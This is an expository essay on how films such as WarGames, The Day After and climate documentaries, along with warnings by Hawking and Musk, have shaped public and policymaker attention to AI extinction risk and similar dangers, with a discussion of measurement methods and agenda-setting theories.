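# Public and policymaker attention to AI extinction risk after films, viral warnings and political remarks

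## How attention to a risk is measured, and why it rises and falls

Extinction risk from AI is the claimed possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. The argument is that companies may build systems more capable than people at planning and science, that nobody knows how to guarantee what such systems will aim at, and that a system with the wrong aims could wipe people out while pursuing them. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) counts the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for shutting AI development down, among the most influential proponents of the claim. Many researchers and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Other researchers think the emphasis is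 wrong. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors at the DAIR Institute, a research organisation, have called for a focus on nearer and more concrete harms, such as biased systems, misinformation and lost jobs.

The idea that AI could cause human extinction reaches a mass audience mainly through popular films and books, viral posts, and widely reported public remarks. These have come at irregular intervals since the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Whether any of them made a difference depends a good deal on what one measures.

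### Attention, concern, salience and action

Attention is how much people search for, report on or talk about a subject in a given period. Concern is how worried people say they are when pollsters ask about a named risk. Salience is how high a subject ranks when people say what matters most to them. Government action means hearings, laws, budgets and new public bodies. Researchers call the short list of subjects that the media, the public or a government is attending to at one time an agenda.

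American opinion about the environment shows that an issue's salience, meaning how readily people name it as a major problem, can fall while concern about it persists. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long. He used the environment as his example, noting that interest in it had surged within a few years, much faster than the environment itself had changed. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, later reviewed a decade of polls and found that "pollution/ecology" had largely disappeared from the answers when pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency, which President Nixon set up in 1970, kept writing and enforcing rules even when few people named pollution as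 a top problem.

### Search indexes and the half-life of attention

Google Trends, the most convenient record of what people search for, does not give numbers of searches. For each day, week or month Google takes a term's share of all searches in the chosen place, divides it by the largest share anywhere in the chosen range of dates, and multiplies by 100:

index = 100 × (share in this period) ÷ (largest share in the range)

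The highest point in any series is therefore always 100, and every other value depends on it. Suppose someone downloads a series that ends in 2025, then downloads it again after a much larger peak in 2026. The figures below are invented.

| Month | Searches per million | Index, series ending 2025 | Index, series ending 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a film, 2018 | 0.1 | 2 | under 1 |
| After the film, 2018 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
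| Peak of 2023 | 5 | 100 | 25 |
| Ordinary month, 2024 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Peak of 2026 | 20 | – | 100 |

The 2023 peak has gone from 100 to 25, although the searches made in 2023 have not changed. Ratios within one download still hold, so the 2023 peak is still two and a half times the ordinary month of 2024, but values from different downloads cannot be compared. Small changes are also harder to see because Google rounds to whole numbers, and the doubling after the invented film of 2018 has almost disappeared.

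A term's share of all searches can fall while the number of searches for it rises, if other searches grow faster. The index also doesn't record why people searched. A frightened parent, a student writing an essay and a compliance officer at a bank may all search for "AI risk".

A convenient way to measure how long a rise lasted is the half-life of attention, the time a series takes to fall halfway from its peak back to its earlier level. If B is the earlier level and P the peak, the halfway mark is B + (P − B) ÷ 2. For example, a series that stood at 10 before a remark and peaked at 90 after it has its halfway mark at 50. If it first falls to 50 on the sixth day after the peak, the half-life is six days. Rescaling multiplies B, P and the halfway mark by the same factor, so it does not change the half-life, apart from rounding. Choosing B is harder, since a subject that was already growing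 has no fixed earlier level. If the series settles above the halfway mark, it has no half-life. The event may have moved the subject to a new level, or something else may have kept attention up. Google supplies long ranges as monthly points, which do not show a rise and fall of six days.

An episode from 2025 shows the danger of reading too much into search data. Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August, and returned to their earlier slow growth on 2 August. If a popular film about AI had opened in the first week of June, it would very likely have been credited with the rise. One suggestion was that the European Commission caused the jump by opening a consultation on 6 June about the rules for high-risk AI systems in the EU's AI Act. But the consultation opened a day after the jump and ran for six weeks, which leaves about two weeks of high searches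 unaccounted for. Interest in a news story also usually rises sharply and then fades, whereas these searches stayed level for eight weeks and then dropped abruptly. That pattern looks more like automated queries or a change in Google's processing than public curiosity, but this is a guess, and the plateau remains unexplained.

### News counts, polls and legislatures

A count of news articles depends on how the articles are collected and filtered. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used 40 keywords to search GDELT, an open database of world news, for English-language coverage of AI in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They retrieved 921,057 links. Restricting these to a curated list of news outlets, a step meant to exclude aggregators and press-release services, left 178,172. Their software could not read most of those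 because of dead links, paywalls and sign-up walls, which left 31,252 articles, about one in thirty of the original links, all from outlets that are free to read. A language model, GPT-4o, identified negative effects of AI in 12,385 of these articles.

Counts by category can mislead as badly as totals. Allaham and colleagues used a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk, one of which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. A fifth of the American articles in their sample touched on this category. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones tended to write about AI that could wipe out humanity. A rise in the category could therefore reflect more fear of extinction or more complaints about chatbots. Coverage also varied by country. Social, economic and environmental harms were covered in 44.6 per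 cent of the South African articles and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones, so a "global" count depends on which countries' newspapers it includes.

Polls are the only one of these measures that can capture concern, but a single survey taken after a film cannot show whether concern changed. Resources for the Future complained that pollsters repeat the same question less often than researchers would like, and when they do return to a subject they may change the wording, which can itself change the answers. With random samples of 1,000 people and answers near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about three percentage points for one poll and more than four for the difference between two, so a comparison of two polls would not reliably detect a small real effect of a film.

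Poll results also depend on whether the question names the risk. Someone may agree with a pollster's statement that AI might end humanity, yet never mention AI when asked to list the country's main problems. The prompted question measures concern, while the open one measures salience.

Parliamentary transcripts are public and searchable, so mentions of a risk are easy to count. But legislatures go into recess, so a remark made in August may go unrepeated there, and one persistent member can produce a trend alone. Some mentions may also be jokes about a film. A lack of mentions doesn't prove inaction either. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively quiet about AI while the European Union, to which Sweden belongs, was passing a law on it.

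### Five theories of rise and decline

Agenda-setting is the process by which the subjects one group emphasizes influence the subjects another group emphasizes. McCombs and Shaw published the founding test in 1972, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town, separating prominent items from minor ones. The media's emphasis on the main issues correlated with the voters' at +.967 for prominent items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 would be a perfect match.

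McCombs and Shaw tested whether voters had simply followed news about the candidate they preferred. They took the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate and compared their priorities with all the news and with news about their own side. The match with all the news was closer in 18 of 24 comparisons. They summarised their findings by quoting the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about" but often fails to tell them what to think.

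The correlations are very high, but they are based on a few issues and on group averages, and McCombs and Shaw conceded that they do not establish cause. National broadcasters are unlikely to have taken their priorities from voters in Chapel Hill, but the war in Vietnam may well have pushed editors and voters in the same direction. Later comparisons have mostly found weaker but still substantial correlations, of +.50 or more. Applied to AI, the theory implies that a film or a remark makes extinction risk more salient only if news outlets pick it up and keep covering it, and that people may rank the subject higher without becoming more convinced that the danger is real.

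Downs was more interested in why public attention to a problem fades. His issue-attention cycle has five stages. In the first, conditions may already be bad and experts alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second, a series of dramatic events alarms the public and produces what Downs called "euphoric enthusiasm" about society's ability to solve the problem. In the third, people gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and that millions benefit from some of the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject and some get bored, and by then another issue is usually gaining attention. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the average stays higher than before the second stage because the programmes and agencies founded during the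 alarm nearly always persist.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt only a minority directly, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and not to be exciting in themselves. Extinction risk from AI fits this description fairly well, since nobody has yet suffered from it, the technology that supposedly creates it is useful to many people, and little about it holds the public's interest between films. One would therefore expect attention to rise sharply after a film or a warning, followed by a brief period of confidence that governments will solve the problem. Attention would then decline as people realize how much they would have to give up to restrain AI, and settle somewhat above its old level.

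Critics have objected that Downs neglected how issues can increase or reduce attention to one another, that five stages are too many, and that new institutions can themselves sustain attention. Downs also let the stages vary in length from issue to issue, so no particular half-life of attention would count against his model. A later test, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle (1985)*, found that organisational activity in government peaked either during the peak of public concern or immediately after it, which suggests looking for new offices and programmes soon after a surge in concern.

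John Kingdon's theory, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, focuses instead on the people who make policy. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, three streams run largely side by side. In the problem stream, conditions come to look like problems that somebody should solve. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. The politics stream is the political climate, including the motives of those in office. Occasionally, a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide for a short period, called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention fades faster than people can draft laws, so the proposal usually has to exist beforehand.

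According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon also found that powerful public symbols and policymakers' personal experiences mostly reinforce issues and perceptions that are already present, and seldom put something on the agenda by themselves. A film would count as such a symbol. On this account, a senator who watches a film about a computer that kills people would be more likely to act, rather than only give a speech, if the senator was already uneasy and an aide had a bill ready.

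Thomas Birkland took up one part of Kingdon's scheme, the focusing event, which is a sudden, widely known event that pushes a problem onto the agenda. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later account of the idea, describes such events as "sudden, rare, and harmful" and able to reveal future harms as well as present ones. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland explained that groups try to expand or contain an issue after an event, and that the outcome depends on the type of event and on how the people working on that policy are organised. He compared two American accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 did visible damage, and Birkland credits the outrage over it with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had intangible effects, in a field where opinion was already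 polarised, and had less influence on policy.

Films and remarks are not focusing events by Birkland's definition because they neither do harm nor reveal it, though they might prepare people to interpret such an event. An incident in which an AI system did visible damage would qualify, but its effect on policy would still depend on whether groups were ready to use it and whether opponents could suppress discussion of it.

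Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied much longer periods. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, began with nuclear power. In 1955 Americans believed it would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and two decades later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. Such reversals gave rise to punctuated-equilibrium theory. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* explains how the same institutions, run by people with limited attention, produce both long runs of small adjustments and occasional sharp changes. Most of the time specialists manage a subject out of public view. When the prevailing image of the subject changes, outsiders get involved, and policy may shift abruptly. The institutions created during that burst of activity then govern the next quiet period.

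On that view, most films and warnings should have no effect on policy, but a few that arrive when the established image of AI is already losing support should coincide with large, rapid policy changes. Downs also expected agencies to outlast public interest, but he saw them as a by-product of the cycle, whereas Baumgartner and Jones treat them as the main thing to look for because they change who makes later decisions. The theory is poor at predicting when change will happen and gives no way to tell in advance which film will matter.

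### Who set the agenda in Sweden after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Bruinsma and colleagues used the Swedish press to find out who led the debate that followed. Sweden is an interesting case because its parties have traditionally shaped public opinion. In the 1980s and 1990s, voters there followed their party representatives on the then-new subject of computers and robotics. Earlier research had also found that issues with more coverage in traditional Swedish news media tended to become more important to the public over time, though it found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda.

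The team searched a newspaper archive for opinion articles mentioning artificial intelligence between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318 and kept 74 after reading them, because more than three-quarters mentioned AI only in passing. A keyword count would have included all 318. Three Swedish-speaking academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the texts among themselves and classified each as having no argument about risk, a short-term risk or a long-term risk. They counted a risk only if it was part of the article's core argument. The long-term category included hypothetical scenarios as well as threats to humanity's existence, so it is broader than extinction.

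The number of articles published rose markedly from January 2023, but most of the growth was in articles about short-term risk. Of the 74 articles published over the whole period, 32 had no core argument about risk, 31 dealt with short-term risk and 11 with long-term risk. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while academics and people in industry wrote four together. Of the 11 articles on long-term risk, academics wrote eight, people in industry one and the mixed teams two. Politicians wrote none of these, and nine of their 14 articles contained no argument about risk.

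Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, not a political one, was steering the debate. Their figures support this for opinion pages but do not show that the public followed. The researchers did not ask Swedes how they ranked AI against other subjects, so the study tests only half of what McCombs and Shaw proposed. The academics were also divided. None of the 15 entries for computer scientists fell in the long-term category, and the four long-term articles by mathematicians were all written by the same person.

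## Films about war and climate, 1983 to 2006, and how long their effects lasted

The best-known example of a film changing government policy is *WarGames*, which opened across the United States on 3 June 1983. In it, a teenager dials into the main computer of NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, thinks he has found a new game, and nearly starts a third world war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, the evening after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what followed from Reagan Library documents and interviews with participants.

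On 8 June Reagan met his national-security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear weapons and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". According to Kaplan, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies across several agencies. Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

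Reagan's directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), described communications and computer systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation". He ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, and to protect systems with other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat. A steering group of cabinet members and other senior officials would oversee the work, with a committee of department and agency representatives under it. Reagan made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the "national manager" for communications and computer security. The director could examine government systems for weaknesses and approve all the standards and equipment that protected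 them.

The central danger in *WarGames* is a computer that makes decisions about nuclear weapons, but the released text of the directive contains nothing about such computers. Reagan had asked about break-ins, and his officials dealt with those. The subtitle of MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* suggests that readers can thank the film's star for the lack of accidental nuclear wars. This is presumably a joke, but it credits the film with solving a problem that the directive never addressed.

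### Computer security before and after *WarGames*

Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had been worrying about the subject for sixteen years. *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's 2016 history of cyber war, starts with a paper that the engineer Willis Ware presented in April 1967. Ware ran the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the Air Force. The Pentagon was about to launch the ARPANET, which grew into the internet, and Ware warned that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and move around freely. The ARPANET's chief scientist asked his superiors not to burden the project with a security requirement. By the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, the NSA had its own Computer Security Center. Vessey's staff sent Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was then the Pentagon's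 liaison with the agency, and Latham supplied the answer that Vessey gave the president.

Ware had also helped with the film. In 1980 its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, were unsure whether a boy with a telephone modem could plausibly reach a military computer, so Lasker rang RAND. Ware, who had helped to design NORAD's software, told them that the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends. The writers did not know that Ware sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board, so one of the government's own advisers had confirmed to them the weakness that the president later asked about.

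An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), does not mention *WarGames*. Neither does the attached routing sheet, dated 7 September 1983, on which a CIA officer explained the draft's origins to a superior. Ken deGraffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite a November 1977 presidential directive on protecting telecommunications. The group had a draft from the NSA when it first met on 29 August, and it met again on 6 September. The officer noted that the new draft covered computers, which significantly changed the policy's scope, and that the NSA's role was controversial. He wanted proper consultation, which another recent telecommunications directive had not received before it went out.

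These dates fit Kaplan's account, since the group met less than twelve weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey, but they also fit a routine revision of a policy that was nearly six years old. The addition of computers is the best evidence that the film mattered, because Reagan had asked about computers. But others were pressing for the same change. In October 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, testified on weaknesses in federal computer security. GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) called for a comprehensive policy. The film probably sped up the revision and may have widened it, but the government would very likely have adopted a computer security policy before long anyway. This fits John Kingdon's finding that powerful symbols mostly reinforce concerns that policymakers already have.

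The arrangement Reagan approved did not last long in its original form. In the summer of 1985, GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) described the directive as a positive step towards a policy framework. In October 1986, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) went further, covering information in federal computers that was not secret. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving an agency barred from spying on Americans any authority over civilian computers. Congress removed that authority with the Computer Security Act of 1987. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) noted that the directive already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose, so the two sides disagreed largely about who should be in charge.

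President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 in July 1990 with the White House's *National Security Directive 42* (1990). The interagency committee survived under a slightly longer name. Hansche, in *Committee on National Security Systems*, describes its task as considering technical matters and developing operating policies, almost the same words that Reagan's directive had used in 1984. Kaplan writes that the issue vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years, until a series of real intrusions during Bill Clinton's presidency, and that the officials who then had to deal with it had either forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it. Anthony Downs would have predicted both the politicians' loss of interest and the committee's survival. The public played little part throughout, and no surge of public concern was needed because one viewer, Reagan, had the power to order a review.

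### *The Day After* and its hundred million viewers

*The Day After* is a better test of how a film can affect a whole population. ABC broadcast this television drama on 20 November 1983. In it, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City, and the survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, sicken and die. *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, more than half of American adults. Another estimate is over 80 million. On either figure, few programmes had ever had a larger audience. Forty-six per cent of all homes with a television watched it, and 62 per cent of the sets in use at that hour were tuned to it.

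Both sides of the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to change minds. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, got advance copies and organised viewing parties. The preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal time on ABC for defenders of deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by being able to retaliate. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and a group of antinuclear doctors kept the following day free to treat distressed viewers.

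The expected hysteria did not occur. Overpeck found that the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls, and ABC's switchboards took about 1,000, most of them supportive. Some people were badly upset. One viewer in Houston reported nearly passing out, and a ten-year-old girl who seemed to be watching alone called a television station in Washington. News reports tended to open with people like these, even when they described as many others who had taken the film calmly.

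For *Before and After The Day After* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran two random national telephone surveys on the evening the film aired, one before it and one after. They also examined calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film had not transformed views on armaments and nuclear war, and no new movement appeared. The one change that surprised them was a rise in support for Reagan, of the kind presidents often get in an international crisis. In a poll reported by *Time*, people who had seen the film were likewise more supportive of Reagan's nuclear policies, and they thought war less likely.

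A household survey found much larger effects because it asked about different things. In *Fallout From The Day After*, the psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them. They thought they were less likely to survive one, and fewer wanted to. They felt less able to prevent a war, and their feelings about the prospect had become more passive, which the psychologists described as a depressive reaction. Yet they also said they were more likely to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak thought that opinion polls had missed these effects by concentrating on what people wanted the government to do.

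Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attributed this to the controversy, which had filled newspapers and magazines for weeks. If they were right, the same-evening surveys would have missed much of the film's influence, because people interviewed before the broadcast had already been exposed to the publicity. But a change among both viewers and non-viewers could also have other causes. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in Geneva on missiles in Europe. Answering a long questionnaire about nuclear war two weeks earlier may also have led participants to think more about the subject.

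Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also interviewed people before and after the broadcast for *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985). Their results similarly suggest that it affected how much people thought and worried about nuclear war more than which policies they preferred. Bernard Cohen had made much the same point about the press.

Support for a freeze already had little room to rise, since polls had put it as high as eight in ten by 1982. In a poll of late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Hardly anyone disputed the film's portrayal of such a war as terrible, but Americans disagreed about how to prevent one, which the film did not address. As many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze as supported one, so a viewer could come away more frightened and still be unsure about the policy.

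The government made use of this. As soon as the film ended, ABC put George Shultz, the secretary of state, on the air. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said American policy had been based on that view for decades. An evening news programme followed two families of campaigners. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called the film propaganda, while the Bartons, who wanted a nuclear freeze, thought it would rouse the complacent. Neither family could name a scene that had changed or confirmed its view. Overpeck concludes that the debate about nuclear weapons shaped the response to the film more than the film shaped the debate.

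There is little evidence of how long the reaction lasted. Six months after the broadcast, a *New York Times* reporter interviewed high-school students in New York and Chicago. One, about to vote for the first time, said that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in the student's choice and that the film had something to do with it. Another called the film a flop that he and his friends had discussed for a few days before they tired of it. A few interviews cannot show how quickly the reaction faded, and no researcher seems to have followed up with a large sample that long after the broadcast.

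### What the film did to Reagan

The most ambitious claim about *The Day After* is that it helped end the arms race by changing President Reagan's mind. Reagan saw a tape of it at Camp David almost six weeks before the public did. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October calls it "powerfully done" and "very effective", and says it "left me greatly depressed". Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) lists the film among the events that autumn that produced "a stark reversal in Reagan’s rhetoric and policy".

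The film left Reagan depressed, but he did not respond as the freeze movement had hoped. According to Overpeck, he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He ordered faster research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down missiles in flight, which he had announced in March, before either film appeared. He also went ahead with placing new American missiles in Europe. Two days after the broadcast, he told reporters that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

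Reagan had also been afraid of nuclear war for some time. In February 1982 he received his first full briefing on American plans for fighting one. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* includes an outline of that briefing and describes him as one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War. He had more reasons for fear in the autumn of 1983. Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and in early November the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations to attack. According to Reagan's *Diary Entry*, his defence secretary and General Vessey briefed him on 18 November, two days before the broadcast. He later wrote that the sequence of events in the briefing resembled the film's. The National Security Archive (2013) also published his response to intelligence that Soviet leaders had really feared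 an American attack. He thought that perhaps "they are scared of us", and he wanted to meet them face to face.

Sources even disagree about when Reagan changed course. Military History Now points to speeches of early 1984, while Kaplan puts the main rethinking in Reagan's second term, especially after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985. The treaty that removed the new missiles from Europe came in December 1987, four years after the broadcast of *The Day After*. It is reasonable to say that the film upset a president who already dreaded nuclear war and gave him something to compare his briefings with. Nobody has tied it to a particular decision on arms control, but a fairly short chain of named people connects *WarGames* to NSDD-145.

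### Climate films and the people who saw them

Researchers were ready for two films of the 2000s, so they could measure their effects more closely. *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, is a disaster film in which an abrupt change in ocean currents brings on a new ice age within days. *An Inconvenient Truth*, released two years later, is a documentary built around a lecture on global warming by former vice-president Al Gore.

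A few weeks after *The Day After Tomorrow* opened, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed a national sample of American adults and compared those who had seen the film with those who had not. He reported in the magazine *Environment* in 2004 that viewers were more worried about global warming, thought its effects on the United States were more likely, and were more likely to say they would act or vote accordingly. About half of the viewers said the film had made them more worried. He also found that the film received more than ten times as much news coverage as the United Nations' main scientific report on climate change, published in 2001.

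People who already worry about the climate may be more likely to see a film about it, which would explain part of this difference. Asking viewers whether the film affected them only partly solves this problem, because people are poor judges of what has changed their minds. Leiserowitz also surveyed people only once, so his figures cannot show whether the extra worry lasted. He estimated that about a tenth of American adults saw the film in cinemas. If the film raised the proportion of worried people among them by ten percentage points, the national figure would rise by one point, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not detect.

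In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after the same film and held group discussions with some of them about a month later. *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006) reports that viewers were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks after seeing the film, but less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. They had trouble separating the science from the invention, and the film's ice age, which arrives in a few days, may have made milder, better-supported predictions seem like fiction too. Many said they were strongly motivated to act, but viewers did not know what they could usefully do. Lowe and colleagues claimed only a short-term change in attitudes.

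*An Inconvenient Truth* suggested actions viewers could take in its closing credits. Jessica Nolan tested the film's effect in two studies, published in 2010, one surveying cinemagoers before and after they watched it and the other using university students. Viewers knew more about the causes of global warming afterwards, were more concerned, and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. When Nolan followed up the students some weeks later, their greater willingness had not necessarily led to action. The student study is useful because its participants had not chosen the film themselves, though students are hardly typical of the public.

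Grant Jacobsen avoided questionnaires altogether. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011) he looked at purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, to make up for the buyer's own. He compared American postal areas within ten miles of one where a cinema had shown the film with areas further away. Places where cinemas show a documentary about the climate probably contain more people who buy offsets anyway, so he compared changes in purchases and not their levels:

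relative increase = (near after ÷ near before) ÷ (far after ÷ far before) − 1

For example, if purchases rose from 100 to 120 in the distant areas and from 100 to 180 in the nearby ones, the relative increase would be 1.8 ÷ 1.2 − 1, or 50 per cent. These purchase figures are invented, but Jacobsen did find a 50 per cent relative increase in the two months after the film's release. Purchases in the two groups of areas followed similar patterns at other times, which makes it less likely that the increase occurred because the nearby areas were becoming greener faster.

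The 50 per cent increase may include the effect of interviews and local news, since Gore's publicity may have been heaviest in the cities where the film was showing. But people in distant areas could also read about the film or drive further to see it, which would make the estimate too low. Few households bought offsets in 2006, so a large percentage increase represents a small number of people. Still, Jacobsen measured how people spent their money, which none of the surveys did.

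When he looked at the buyers a year later, he found little evidence that those who had bought offsets because of the film bought them again. The extra purchases seem to have been mostly one-time responses made within weeks of the film. This result is the clearest measurement of decay in any of these cases, but it does not give a half-life, because he did not track the same buyers' interest week by week. Someone who stopped buying offsets may also have kept worrying about the climate or begun to drive less.

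### What to expect of a film about AI

This evidence suggests that a popular film about AI would make its viewers more worried. It would also draw attention from many people who don't see it, provided that journalists argue about it for long enough. It would have less effect on which policies people support. If the film gave viewers something easy to do, some would do it, most of them soon after watching, but few would still be doing it a year later. A national poll would probably show no change unless the audience were enormous.

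Whether a film leads to government action depends on work that officials have already done or started. *WarGames* influenced policy because the president asked a question that specialists could already answer, and because they had an old directive they could rewrite. Similarly, forty years later, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while his staff were preparing an order on AI. The resulting policy may also address only the part of the film that officials know how to handle. The 1984 policy dealt with unauthorised access to computers, but not with the danger of a machine that could not tell a game from a war.

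*WarGames* is also famous because it led to a directive, so it is not typical of films. Reagan often watched films after dinner at Camp David, and hardly any of the others had that result. NBC showed the miniseries *World War III* in 1982, and *Testament*, about a Californian town dying of radiation, reached cinemas within weeks of *The Day After*. No one claims that either changed a policy. Without further information about a new film on a frightening technology, the best forecast is that it will have no visible effect on government.

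The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to audiences. *The Day After* aired free on one of a handful of channels and reached over half of American adults in one evening. People choose to watch a cinema film or streamed documentary about AI, and many of them will already be worried. They may have little room to become more worried, or they may be unusually easy to persuade, so we cannot infer from a survey of them how the rest of the country would react.

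Nuclear war was also a familiar danger. Americans had seen photographs of Hiroshima and had lived with the threat for nearly forty years, so they had little to learn from *The Day After*. Global warming was already measurable in 2004, when *The Day After Tomorrow* came out. Nobody has seen an AI try to kill everyone, and many viewers may get most of what they know about the idea from a film. This could make films about AI more influential than the earlier ones, but it could equally make the danger easier to dismiss. That happened to some extent in Lowe's study, where viewers thought extreme events less likely after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*.

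Finally, the films about war and climate appeared when worried viewers already had ways to act. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, and the freeze movement had a simple demand and local groups that viewers could join. Viewers of *An Inconvenient Truth* could buy a carbon offset. For most of the period since *WarGames*, people frightened by a film about AI had no comparable movement to join and no agreed demand to support. For that reason alone, one would expect films about AI to have led to less public action than films about war and climate, even if audiences found them just as frightening.

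## Warnings by Hawking and Musk and films about killer robots, 2014 to 2022

The idea that AI could cause human extinction reached general news in 2014. That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine able to improve itself might soon become far more intelligent than any human, and that people would risk extinction if they managed its development badly. He sometimes compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are close to dying out while a more intelligent primate dominates the planet. The book was dense, but it became a *New York Times* best-seller. Khatchadourian (2015) profiled Bostrom for *The New Yorker* in *The Doomsday Invention* and found that he was in demand as a speaker, from Google's headquarters to a presidential commission in Washington.

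Elon Musk, the head of the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August. On 24 October, while taking questions at a centenary event for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department, he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat, compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulation, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Kedmey (2014) retold the *Washington Post*'s report for *Time* under the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, which didn't mention regulation, and *Fortune* republished the article three days after the event.

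Stephen Hawking also gave his warning in reply to a question, which was about his new typing software. Motor neurone disease had left the physicist unable to speak, and the software learned which word he might want next. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, he called such primitive AI very useful. But he said full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster while people evolved too slowly to compete. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a long time but conceded that a machine cleverer than us might conceivably destroy us. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) reported the story in New Zealand before 9 p.m. London time that day. Neither Musk's remark nor Hawking's seems to have led to any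 official action.

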